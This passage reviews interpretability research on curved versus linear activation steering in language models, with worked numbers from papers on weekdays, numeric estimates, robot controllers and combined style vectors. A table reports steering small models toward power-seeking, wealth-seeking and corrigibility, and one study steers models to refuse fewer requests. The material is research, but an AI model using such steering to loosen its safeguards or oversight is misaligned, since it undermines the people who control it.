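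The difference between the layers matters for interpreting the smooth path. Only four layers remain after layer 28, so changing the activation there affects the next-word scores fairly directly, and the model has little computation left that could treat an intermediate position differently from a day. After layer 2, nearly all of the computation remains. When Gupta and colleagues followed the layer-2 intervention through the network, the contrast between the days and the gaps increased from layer to layer.

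They measured sensitivity in different directions in three models. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference:

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the space of the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
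| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama, the regions of low sensitivity also extend inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, which gives the paper its title. But the contrast is large only for movement along the ring. For all directions together, it is 12% in Llama and almost absent in GPT-2 XL, the oldest model, so the case for seven states is weaker there.

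The changing scores of the seven English words for the days seem to explain much of the staircase, but not all of it. Removing those words from the output before measuring the change made the pattern much weaker but did not eliminate it, and the pattern also appeared in random sets of other words. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes plateaus. Real activations tend to have low sensitivity, but that does not prove that a region with higher sensitivity is foreign to the model.

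### Is there anything between two days?

A value between Tuesday and Wednesday would most plausibly represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early phrases lay nearer to the previous day on the circle and the late phrases nearer to the next day. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, but noted that without such phrases the days form clusters with nothing in between. Their evidence was a plot, and they did not test whether the model uses the shift.

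Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama with sentences that give a clock time and a day. The largest shift was 6.3°, about an eighth of the way to the next day, since neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far. Almost all of the variation between the average activations for different hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

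They then tested whether the position on the ring affects the hour that the model predicts. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards Tuesday or Thursday. If the ring represented time continuously, halfway to Thursday should be around midnight. The predicted time changed by about a minute at most. A push of the same length in the direction that separates early from late phrases, with its component along the ring removed, changed the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. Llama, at least, does represent the time of day, but not as a position on the ring.

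This kind of search can only rule out candidates that someone has thought of, so Gupta and colleagues also looked at ordinary web text. They took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in the name of a day, and recorded the activation at that last token in layer 28. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the circle and plotted the rest in it. At first sight, the result seems to favour a continuous ring or even a filled disc, because the clusters for neighbouring days overlapped. The activations for a single day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days.

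But a context can move an activation for reasons unrelated to the day. To remove such shifts, they ended every excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. Contrast pairs remove shared context in the same way, with two versions instead of seven. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. Different contexts had moved all seven days together and sometimes changed the ring's size, but had hardly rotated it. They conclude that activations from natural text do not systematically occupy the regions between the days.

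The excerpts end with the name of the day, so in a phrase such as "Tuesday night" the model had not yet read "night", and that word could not influence the result. But a shift caused by earlier text would have shown up, and "late on Tuesday" could justify a shift as well as "Tuesday night" could.

In their plots of Mistral's features, Engels and colleagues found a representation for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and one for "winter" between December and January. Both meanings fit their positions, so the gaps on the circle are not all empty. "Weekend" covers both days, not the midnight between them, so a position near their average is sensible. The finding is compatible with a ring that has an eighth state between two of the seven days, but it does not support the idea that every point in the gap has its own meaning. Gupta and colleagues would not have found "weekend" in their web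 excerpts, because they grouped only the names of the seven days.

Days may also be an unusually hard place to find a continuum, since people seldom need a value between two days. Gupta and colleagues say their result may not apply to continuous quantities such as colour.

### Could a split answer express uncertainty?

If a text leaves open whether a meeting is on Tuesday or Friday, the right output gives each day half the probability. The same output looks like a failure if the path from Tuesday to Friday was supposed to go through Wednesday. The midpoint of two activations might therefore represent uncertainty between two values, even if it does not represent a value halfway between them.

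The measure of unnatural output can't settle this. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the output curve to questions with one correct answer, so an even split between distant days counts as unnatural by definition, even if the model produces such splits on other text. No question in the task has an even split between Wednesday and Thursday as its answer either, but that split lies close to the curve because the curve runs from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average.

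A model that scored the days only by their position on the ideal circle could never express "Tuesday or Friday", because the two highest scores would always belong to neighbouring days, wherever the activation lay in the plane. Favouring two days that are three steps apart requires something like the separate components in the calculation above. So the property that makes the straight path skip Wednesday may also be necessary for representing a choice between Tuesday and Friday.

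Gupta and colleagues tested how activations represent uncertainty, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". Five versions ranged from certainty about one day to certainty about the other. They recorded the activation at the final period in layer 28. As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along the spoke of one of the two days. With both days equally likely, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than with full certainty, and its angle to the nearest spoke was almost unchanged. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay on that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing the odds, including percentages, gave the same pattern.

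For an even split, the activations formed two clusters, one near each day. Their average would lie between the days, where few of the activations are, and would look like good evidence for a point that represents "either day". The researchers therefore analysed the clusters separately. They could do this for days two or three steps apart, but the clusters for neighbouring days overlapped too much to separate.

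Wurgaft and colleagues saw something similar with a different kind of uncertainty. They asked Llama 3.1 70B which day comes a given number of days after another, up to 20. The model became less sure of its answer as the number grew. When they computed separate centroids for small and large numbers, the centroids formed several circles arranged roughly like a cylinder. Moving around any of the first three circles still gave the days in order, but the probabilities were spread more evenly across the days on the circles for larger numbers.

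In both experiments, when the model was less certain, its activations did not lie on the arc between two days. This is evidence against reading the smooth transitions along the curved path as degrees of belief in one day or the next. The implications for the straight path are less clear, because the model does not have to name a day at the final period of a sentence. When it is about to name one, and "Tuesday" and "Friday" are equally likely, its activation might well resemble the midpoint of the two days' averages. To test this, one could give the model a text that leaves only those two days open, record the activation just before it names one, and compare it with the midpoint.

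## Continuous quantities: estimates, temperatures and distances

There are numbers between 300 and 700, temperatures between cold and hot, and distances between near and far, whereas the idea of a day between Tuesday and Wednesday is rarely useful. A path from one value of a continuous quantity to another should pass through the values in between and leave other quantities unchanged. The second condition is harder to check with days of the week.

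### Estimating a mean from a list of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave long lists of whole numbers, drawn at random from a normal distribution, to Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its probabilities for the next number can be compared with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely, so the model had in effect estimated two continuous quantities, the mean and the standard deviation.

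The researchers recorded activations at the commas, where the model is about to predict a number. They first varied the mean, using nine values from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. They then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The activations for the different means lay along a smooth curve, and those for the different standard deviations lay along another curve at right angles to it. When both quantities vary, the result is not the sum of the two curves, so the shift in activations that raises the mean depends on the standard deviation.

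They then tried to move the estimate from 300 to 500 in the last layer. The straight-line method subtracts the average activation for a mean of 300 from the average for 700 and adds half of the difference. This brought the mean of the model's predictions to 500 but also made their standard deviation much larger, although the vector was meant to change only the mean. When the researchers instead moved the activations along a smooth curve through the averages for all nine means, the mean reached 500 and the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

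As with the weekdays, the curve does better partly because it passes through the average for the target, here 500. Fitting the curve without that average would be a stricter test.

### Why the halfway point is too wide

The curve in the activations does not by itself explain the wider spread. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and takes weighted sums of its numbers to get the scores. Apart from the rescaling, the scores at the halfway point are therefore the averages of the scores at the two ends. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score of a number x is

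−(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant.

Averaging this over μ = 300 and μ = 700 gives −(x − 500)² / (2σ²) plus another constant, which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original standard deviation. The rescaling multiplies all the scores by a common factor. An average of two vectors tends to be shorter than the vectors, so this factor tends to be greater than 1, which would make the distribution narrower. If the model's outputs were perfectly normal, straight steering would therefore not widen the distribution.

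A likely culprit is the tails. Suppose the model treats all numbers far from the mean as about equally unlikely, so that no score falls more than 5 below the highest one:

| Score of the number | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 300, perfectly normal | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Mean 700, perfectly normal | −12.5 | −8 | −4.5 | −2 |
| Average of the two | −6.5 | −4 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Average if scores stop at −5 | −2.75 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2 |

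In the last row, 300 is about 61% as likely as 500, compared with 14% in the row above. The halfway distribution has a standard deviation of about 220, compared with about 110 at either end. Yet the limit affects only numbers whose probability was below 1% of the peak, so the original predictions would look almost normal. This illustration, which is not based on measurements of Llama, shows how a small departure from the ideal shape at the ends can become a large one halfway between them.

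The wide output also resembles uncertainty between the two estimates. An equal mixture of the two distributions would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224. Llama does produce unusually wide predictions when the evidence changes. In another experiment, the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the predictions soon followed, but their spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So the halfway activation is a poor way to represent a confident estimate of 500, but it may resemble activations that the model produces when the evidence changes. Comparing it with activations recorded just after such a switch would test this.

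### Directions that hold only locally

Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell which of the nine means a list had. The probes' accuracy rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last, compared with 0.11 expected from guessing, so the mean is linearly readable by the usual standard. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs, and its accuracy fell as the pairs got farther away.

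Each part of the curve therefore has a direction that separates smaller means from larger ones, but this direction changes along the curve. On a circle, the directions of travel at two points 20° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so the direction found at one point still works well at the other. At points 90° apart, the directions are perpendicular, and the direction found at one point is useless for separating means at the other.

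The probes changed smoothly with the mean, so the researchers could estimate the probe for 350 from its neighbours without training it. They used this smoothness to steer with a direction that changes along the path, but this steering kept the standard deviation near 100 only for means between 300 and 500. Steering with a single direction, the probe for 700 minus the probe for 300, again changed the standard deviation. The probes were a weaker guide than the curve through the average activations. This might be expected, since a direction that is good for reading a quantity from the activations may differ from the direction in which the activations move as that quantity changes.

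The experiment used only one artificial task, though the curves also appeared in several other models. The steering took place in the last layer, so no later layer could respond to an unusual activation. The steering therefore tests how the model turns its estimate into probabilities, but not how it would reason with an altered estimate.

### Short straight steps

If a direction holds only locally, one can still use straight lines as long as they are short. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight step covering an angle θ lies

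1 − cos(θ/2)

inside the arc. For a step of 120°, that is 0.5, halfway to the centre. For a step of 20°, it is 0.015. Halving a short step reduces the gap to about a quarter, so a path of a few straight pieces can follow a curve quite closely.

Bhalla and colleagues used this kind of path in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For temperature, they ran the sentence "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" with 150 different values and recorded the activation at the last token. They divided the range into 5 to 10 equal bins, averaged the activations in each, and took 5 to 10 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each average and the next. They added the corresponding shifts to the activation of a sentence with a middling temperature, continued the sentence with "which is", and tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably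 along the path.

They ran similar tests with other quantities. For colours, the model read a hexadecimal code, and the test words ranged from "red" to "purple". Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. Years formed a helix. The paper classifies age and temperature as lines, but "line" here describes the order of the values, since the activations still bend in plots.

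Binning the temperatures keeps each step of the path short. If the temperatures lay on a half circle, neighbouring bin averages would be 18° apart with ten bins and 36° apart with five. Each average would lie slightly inside the arc because it blends several temperatures. Including this effect, the path would pass at most 0.02 of the radius inside the arc with ten bins, and 0.06 with five. A straight line from the first of the ten averages to the last would pass up to 0.84 of the radius inside it.

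The test shows that points between neighbouring averages can work as intermediate values, which is evidence that is missing for days of the week. It does not show that following the curve was necessary, because Bhalla and colleagues did not compare their path with that single line. As with days of the week, the result also depends largely on the averages, and "cold" and "chilly" are only coarse indicators of the temperature that the activation represents.

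The sparse autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained on the same layer also divided the curves into local pieces. Most of the features that represented years responded to a limited range of years, with some overlap between ranges. Others responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years. The researchers suggest this is one reason steering with a single feature often fails, because a feature that represents one stretch of a curve pushes activations off the curve elsewhere.

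### Stages of ageing in generated pictures

Image generators allow a more direct check, because one can request an intermediate value and look at the result. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.1 to generate images of five stages of a concept, such as hair that is straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly or coily. They started each set of five images from the same noise and subtracted the set's average activation to remove what the images had in common. For ageing, hair and other concepts, the activations of the three middle stages did not lie on the straight line between the two extremes. When they steered along a straight direction, the image stayed at the first stage for a while and then jumped to the last.

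Their alternative, KANSteer, learns two functions. One, e(x), reads from an activation x how far along the concept it is, and the other, γ(z), gives the point on a curve for each position z. Steering by an amount α adds

γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If the curve is straight, this vector is the same for every activation, as in ordinary steering, but if the curve bends, the vector depends on the starting point.

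They fitted both the curve and a straight direction to all five stages, so the curve did not benefit from additional labels. In the fastest version of FLUX.1, the curve raised a measure of how well the change in the picture matches the change in the description from 0.108 to 0.170. It also reduced the FID, the statistical distance from the reference pictures, from 47.9 to 28.6. They also tested leaving out the later stages when fitting, and the curve still reached those stages more faithfully than the straight direction. This is better evidence than a path through supplied averages, but it tests values beyond the end of the curve rather than in a gap in the middle.

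### Near and far in a robot's controller

The bend can also be sharp. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The arm needs only a rough distance to an object while approaching it, but needs a distance accurate to about a centimetre when grasping it. The researchers trained one linear probe on distances below 15 cm and another on distances from 15 to 70 cm.

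The weights of the two probes were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.04. But even two copies of the same probe, trained on different halves of the data, had a cosine of only about 0.18, so an erasure test gives better evidence that different directions carry near and far distances. Removing 32 directions that carry far distances reduced the share of variation that a probe could predict at long range from 0.84 to almost zero, but a probe at close range still predicted 0.71. Removing the near directions had the opposite effect.

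In another version, the near probe had to give a constant reading beyond 15 cm, and the far probe a constant reading within 15 cm. Both came fairly close. A linear probe's reading cannot stay constant along one part of a straight line and change along another, so the path of the activations must bend around 15 cm.

A difference vector between the farthest and the nearest activations would describe neither part of the range correctly. Suppose the activation is (0, 0) at the object, (0, 1) at 15 cm and (1, 1) at 70 cm. The overall difference is (1, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the change from 0 to 15 cm and with the change from 15 to 70 cm. Its midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), which matches no real distance because the first coordinate corresponds to 42.5 cm and the second to 7.5 cm. Interpolating separately from 0 to 15 cm and from 15 to 70 cm would avoid the problem.

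Some physical quantities in MolmoBot follow curves in activation space, but a straight movement of the gripper through the room stays nearly straight there. The gripper's position occupies three dimensions of the space, and a probe limited to three dimensions predicted 92% of the variation in position. For a quantity like this, the average of two activations should come close to representing the point halfway between the two positions. Researchers therefore can't predict whether a quantity will follow a line or a curve just from knowing that it is continuous.

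The third case was the angle of the wrist, which turns from −172.8° to 172.8°. Its activations form an open arc whose ends are far apart, even though the two end positions are physically only about 14° apart. One fixed vector cannot advance the angle everywhere on this arc, so the researchers trained a small network to map the arc onto a circle, rotated the point on the circle, and mapped it back. Changing the represented angle by 1° made the arm turn 0.33° in the opposite direction. When they held the change for the whole movement, the wrist turned the wrong way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the intended angle.

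This is probably because the activation represents the wrist's current angle, not the commanded one. If the represented angle is too high, the controller turns the wrist back. An intervention can therefore set an intermediate value correctly and still have the opposite effect from the one a researcher might want. The evidence for distance comes from probes, so it is less clear how the arm would respond if the represented distance were changed.

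The division between near and far also appeared in two other robot controllers, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, on recordings of real robots.

### Curveball steering

All of these curves require examples with known intermediate values. Two methods from 2026 try to find a curved path without them. Curveball steering, from Raval and colleagues, needs examples with and without a behaviour, but no intermediate cases. It replaces the numbers in an activation with new coordinates based on their products, up to degree two or three, and keeps only the coordinates along which the examples vary most. (The technique is called polynomial kernel principal component analysis.) Steering then takes four steps:

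1. Compute the activation's new coordinates.
2. Move them in a straight line, in the direction from the average of one class to the average of the other.
3. Convert the result back into an activation. The conversion is approximate, because most points in the new coordinates do not correspond exactly to any activation.
4. Add back the part of the original activation that the new coordinates had left out.

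Since the new coordinates are a curved function of the old ones, the straight movement becomes a curved path in activation space, and its direction and length depend on the starting point.

To see when this should help, Raval and colleagues measured distortion, the length of the shortest path along the surface on which activations lie, divided by the straight-line distance. For an arc of a circle, the ratio is

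(θ/2) / sin(θ/2),

which is 1.005 for 20°, 1.21 for 120° and 1.57 for half a circle. For real activations, they first had to learn the surface. They trained networks that compress each activation into a short code and reconstruct it, and measured the shortest path between two codes by how much the reconstruction changes along it. They averaged the ratio over 500 random pairs for each concept and found many values well above 1.

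These ratios are difficult to interpret. The paper measures the straight-line distance between the codes, but measures the curved distance in the activation space. A network that tripled every distance would therefore give a ratio of 3 even on a flat surface. The curved distance also includes a penalty where the reconstruction is uncertain, so a high ratio may reflect scale or sparse data, not only a bend. *PersonaManifold* also uses a ratio of curved to straight distance, and reports that for pairs of personas with a high ratio, the straight line crosses regions with no observed personas.

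In artificial data on spheres, where the curvature was known, Curveball and straight steering performed about equally well on gently curved surfaces. On strongly curved ones, the straight method left the surface, and Curveball's deviation was about a third as large. The results for language models were more mixed:

| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 / 14.9 | 16 / 47 |
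| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 / 6.7 | 15 / 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 / 25.4 | 14 / 24 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 / 93.4 | 21 / 17 |
| Sadness | 85 / 100 | 15.4 / 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 / 90 | 41.4 / 37.9 |
| Rudeness | 61 / 100 | 85.7 / 26.1 |
| Humour | 85 / 75 | 54.9 / 28.2 |

(In each cell, the first figure is for straight steering and the second for Curveball. The first four rows give the increase in the probability of the matching answer to a multiple-choice question, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in another model's rating of free text, out of 100.)

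Curveball had the larger effect in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In free text, it did better in three cases and worse in four, and for rudeness in Llama the straight vector was more than three times as effective. The abstract's claim that Curveball consistently outperforms linear steering therefore fits only the multiple-choice results.

The tests also measure how far a behaviour moves, not whether the path passes through sensible intermediate degrees of it. Part of the gain may not come from following a curve. When Raval and colleagues divided Llama's activations for corrigibility into clusters, the best straight vector for each cluster differed considerably from the overall one. Such clusters can also cause low agreement between individual activation differences. A method that adapts to the starting point would then do better than one fixed vector, but so might a small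 set of straight vectors, one for each cluster.

They propose checking, before choosing a method, whether Curveball makes larger changes to activations that are farther from their counterparts in the other class. The rank correlation between distance and size of change was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours where Curveball won in Llama, and −0.42 for corrigibility, where it lost. For humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, it was between 0 and 0.14 and gave little guidance.

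### Shortest paths measured by the output

Oozeer and colleagues start from the model's output instead. Their method, Riemannian-manifold steering, treats a change to an activation as large only if it changes the output. It compares the probabilities p and q that the model gives to the possible answers after two different prompts, using the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)),

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no answer in common. The researchers train a network to turn each activation into a code, so that distances between codes match these distances between outputs. They then divide a path between two activations into 50 steps and adjust it until its total length in the codes is as small as possible. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but nobody has to label the prompts or put the answers in order.

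They tested it in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, on the four tasks for which Wurgaft and colleagues had fitted a curve through labelled averages:

| Task | Unnatural output, straight / labelled curve / learned path | In-between answers reached, labelled curve / learned path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.101 / 0.101 / 0.009 | 37% / 63% |
| Months | 0.112 / 0.115 / 0.046 | 82% / 50% |
| Letters | 0.026 / 0.023 / 0.035 | 59% / 28% |
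| Ages | 0.188 / 0.208 / 0.531 | 95% / 14% |

Outputs along the learned path were more natural for days and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4 respectively, but less natural than with either alternative for letters and ages. The learned path always ended with a higher probability for the target. For ages, this probability was 0.79, compared with 0.14 for either alternative.

This last advantage cannot come from the shape of the path, because all three paths end at the same average activation. The learned path replaces all 4,096 numbers of the activation, while the straight line and the labelled curve change only 64 dimensions and leave the rest as it was in the original prompt. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also trained versions of their method that worked within the 64 dimensions, and these were no better than the straight line in any of the 22 combinations of version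 and task. They leave the obvious comparison, a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, for later work.

For the weekdays, they checked the learned measure against an exact calculation through the model's remaining layers. The two paths differed on average by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. This supports the approximation, although two nearly straight paths would also agree this closely.

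The Hellinger distance plausibly explains the poor result for ages, the only task here with a truly continuous quantity. The distance ignores order, so once two outputs hardly overlap, it is close to 1 whether the ages are 10 or 40 years apart. A path from 20 to 60 that lowers the probability of one while raising that of the other has a length of at most π/(2√2) ≈ 1.11. A path through the ages in between replaces one answer with the next many times, and each complete replacement adds another 1.11, so the shortest path skips those ages.

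The measured lengths fit this account. When the quantity was age, the outputs covered an average length of 1.10 along the learned path and 8.1 along the labelled curve. Oozeer and colleagues interpret the larger figure as a sign that the labelled curve overshoots, but any path that visits dozens of ages in turn is long by this measure. A distance that accounted for the number of years between ages would not favour paths that skip ages, but someone would have to supply the order of the ages, which the method was designed not to need.

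## Mixing two tasks or several traits in one vector

No task lies between translating a number into German and translating it into Italian, the way other ages lie between 20 and 60. A model halfway between the two tasks could still do something sensible, such as giving each translation half of the probability. Traits such as formality and concision can occur in the same text, so a vector that combines the two should produce both.

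### Averages of two task vectors

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "11+26 → 37" and several similar lines, a model completes "91+83 →" with the sum. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues found that a single activation, called the task vector, can contain much of the information about such a task. Researchers record the task vector from a prompt with examples and patch it into a prompt that contains only a new question. The model then performs the task without seeing the examples.

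Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, studied prompts that mix examples of several tasks. One prompt for Llama-3 70B contained sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, with 20 examples of each in random order. The model assigned probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11% to the four versions of the correct answer. A small GPT-2 network also mixed tasks, although each of its training prompts had contained only one task. When half the examples copied the second character of a string and half copied the sixth, the network gave each of those characters a probability of about 50%. Models can therefore reach a state between two tasks on ordinary inputs.

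Xiong and colleagues studied how Llama-3 8B represents such a state by extracting task vectors from pure and mixed prompts and plotting them in a plane. Vectors from prompts with two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for those tasks, and vectors from even mixtures of three tasks lay near the middle. The plot could be misleading, because they used linear discriminant analysis to choose a plane that separates the groups. If mixed prompts also moved the activation at right angles to the plane, the plot would not show it.

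They then patched in the weighted average

V = λ·V₁ + (1 − λ)·V₂

and measured the model's answers to 100 new questions at each value of λ. For one pair of tasks, the model had to copy either the first or the second number in an expression such as "30@50=". For the other, it had to translate a two-digit number into German or Italian. In both cases, intermediate averages gave some probability to both correct answers. But the probabilities followed λ less closely than they followed the share of examples in a mixed prompt, and irrelevant answers became more likely. In the translation tasks, irrelevant answers together had a large share of the probability, although the German and Italian words usually remained the two most likely answers.

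Plateaus around the two activations could explain why the change was less linear. Another possible reason is that averaging activations tends to average the model's scores, while a mixture of tasks should average its probabilities. Suppose that each task gives its own answer 90%, the other task's answer 0.1% and everything else 9.9%, divided in the same way for both tasks:

| Weight on the first task | Average of the probabilities | Average of the scores |
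|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0 / 0.1 / 9.9 | 90.0 / 0.1 / 9.9 |
| 75% | 67.5 / 22.6 / 9.9 | 61.1 / 2.0 / 36.8 |
| 50% | 45.1 / 45.1 / 9.9 | 18.9 / 18.9 / 62.3 |

(Each cell gives the percentages for the first task's answer, the second task's answer and all other answers.)

Averaging the scores favours answers that are possible under both tasks. It lowers the scores of the two correct answers, because each has a very low score under the other task, but it doesn't lower the scores of the irrelevant ones. This calculation treats everything after the patch as linear, so it can't predict the numbers for Llama, but it produces both observed differences from a mixed prompt.

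### Two answers or one blend

Xiong and colleagues describe the behaviour on mixed prompts with the formula

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt),

which they call an over-simplification. According to this formula, the model divides its probability among tasks, and each possible answer belongs to one of them. For "30@50=", an even mixture answers 30 half of the time and 50 half of the time. A blend of the two tasks would produce a third answer that suits neither one alone, such as 40.

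The patching experiment provides evidence only of a mixture. It could hardly have detected a blend, because the researchers counted every answer except the two correct ones as irrelevant. An answer of 40 would have been grouped with nonsense.

Xiong and colleagues report that once a model has produced the first token, it usually continues with a single task rather than a mixture, which they call generation collapse. This would be expected if the state before the first token represents uncertainty about the task, because the first token can reduce that uncertainty. For example, the beginning of a German word is good evidence that the task is translation into German.

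The difference between a mixture and a blend matters more for traits, because the two can get the same average ratings. Suppose a model writes formal, long-winded texts half the time and casual, concise ones the other half. Its average ratings for formality and conciseness would both be middling, just as if every text were fairly formal and fairly concise. To tell the two cases apart, one has to check whether both traits occur in the same text.

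### Adding or averaging steering vectors

A task vector replaces an activation, so it has to resemble one, and averaging is the natural way to combine two of them. A steering vector is added to an activation, so two of them can both be added in full. Let u₁ and u₂ be steering vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c. The projection of their sum on either vector is 1 + c, and that of their average is (1 + c)/2. If the vectors are at right angles, the sum contains each trait at full strength and the average contains each at half strength. If c is −0.6, each vector cancels 60% of the other, and the sum has a projection of only 0.4 on each.

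Some researchers orthogonalize the vectors first, which means subtracting from u₂ its component along u₁. The sum then has a projection of exactly 1 on u₁ and of 1 + c − c² on u₂:

| Cosine between the vectors | Sum | Average | Sum after orthogonalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 1.0 / 0.04 |
| 0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.24 |

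(In each cell, the first figure is the projection on u₁ and the second the projection on u₂.)

Orthogonalizing two conflicting vectors therefore preserves one trait and nearly eliminates the other, depending on the order of the vectors. Multiplying the plain sum by 2.5 gives a vector with a projection of 1 on both. But its length is 2.24, compared with 1.41 for the sum of two vectors at right angles, and adding a longer vector tends to make text less coherent.

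The sum and the average of the same vectors point in the same direction, so choosing between them only changes the strength. This matters when the number of traits changes but the strength setting does not. For example, the sum of four perpendicular unit vectors has a length of 2, while their average has a length of 0.5 and contains only a quarter of each trait vector.

### Combining writing styles

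Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions and rhyme. For each vector they chose layer 16 or 20 and searched for the strength that expressed the trait most while keeping the average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. They then combined pairs of vectors in four ways:

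- Orthogonalized sum: multiply each vector by its own strength and add them after removing the overlap.
- Different layers: add each vector at its own layer, or at neighbouring layers if both were tuned for the same one.
- Tuned mean: average the two vectors after multiplying each by its own strength.
- Unit-norm mean: scale each vector to length 1, average them and multiply the result by one common strength.

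| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized sum | 46.8 (−28.5) / 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) / 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) / 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) / 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 (−29.9) / 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) / 65.0 |
| Unit-norm mean, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) / 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) / 94.5 |
| Unit-norm mean, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) / 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) / 87.6 |

(Each cell gives the average expression of the two traits out of 100, the change from steering with one trait at a time, and the coherence out of 100.)

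Every method reduced trait expression by at least 15 points compared with single vectors. In Qwen, the unit-norm mean at layer 20 produced stronger trait expression and more coherent output than the first three methods. In Llama, the unit-norm means produced more coherent output but weaker trait expression.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that adding the vectors at one layer may allow the model to balance competing effects, but a difference in strength could explain much of the result more simply. They set the common strength to twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. With two traits, averaging halves that strength, so each vector is added at about its natural length and the method is close to a plain sum. The individually tuned strengths, in contrast, could be as high as 5.5 times the natural length. The first three rows also overlap, because the orthogonalized sum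 and the tuned mean both use the different-layers method whenever two traits were tuned for different layers. It would be more informative to vary the overall strength of every method and compare expression at equal coherence.

Subbiah and colleagues also tested up to four traits at once on summaries and emails. Expression fell with each added trait, and with four traits most methods scored zero or less on a scale from −2 to 2. With the unit-norm mean, however, the text became more coherent as the number of traits grew. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since the common strength stayed the same while the average vector became shorter. If the trait vectors are at right angles, going from two traits to four shortens the average by 29% and halves each trait's contribution. They conclude that the strength probably needs to be tuned again for each number of traits.

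### Language, length and format

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, obtained better results with less closely related attributes. They combined a vector for the output language with one for conciseness, one for refusing fewer requests, or both. Each vector had length 1, and they added it at the layer where it worked best. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 6 for language and layer 14 for the two behaviours. The score was the harmonic mean of success on each attribute and the relevance of the answer, so failure on any of them lowered the whole score.

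Across two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, steering for language and fewer refusals scored higher on average than prompting for the same attributes, as did steering for language, fewer refusals and conciseness together. Steering for language and conciseness mostly scored lower than prompting, and its scores varied more between languages. However, the prompted models often refused anyway, so a steering vector that is good at preventing refusals would beat the prompt even if combining it with another vector did some harm.

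Kang and colleagues note that the vectors are nearly at right angles and suggest that this may be a prerequisite for combining them. But two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. They offer the slightly positive cosine between language and conciseness in late layers as a reason for the weaker result, but a positive cosine should strengthen both attributes. The overlap also occurs in late layers, while they inserted the vectors earlier and at different depths. The weaker result may also come from how they measured conciseness. They counted the tokens saved compared with a baseline, and the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others, as they also mention.

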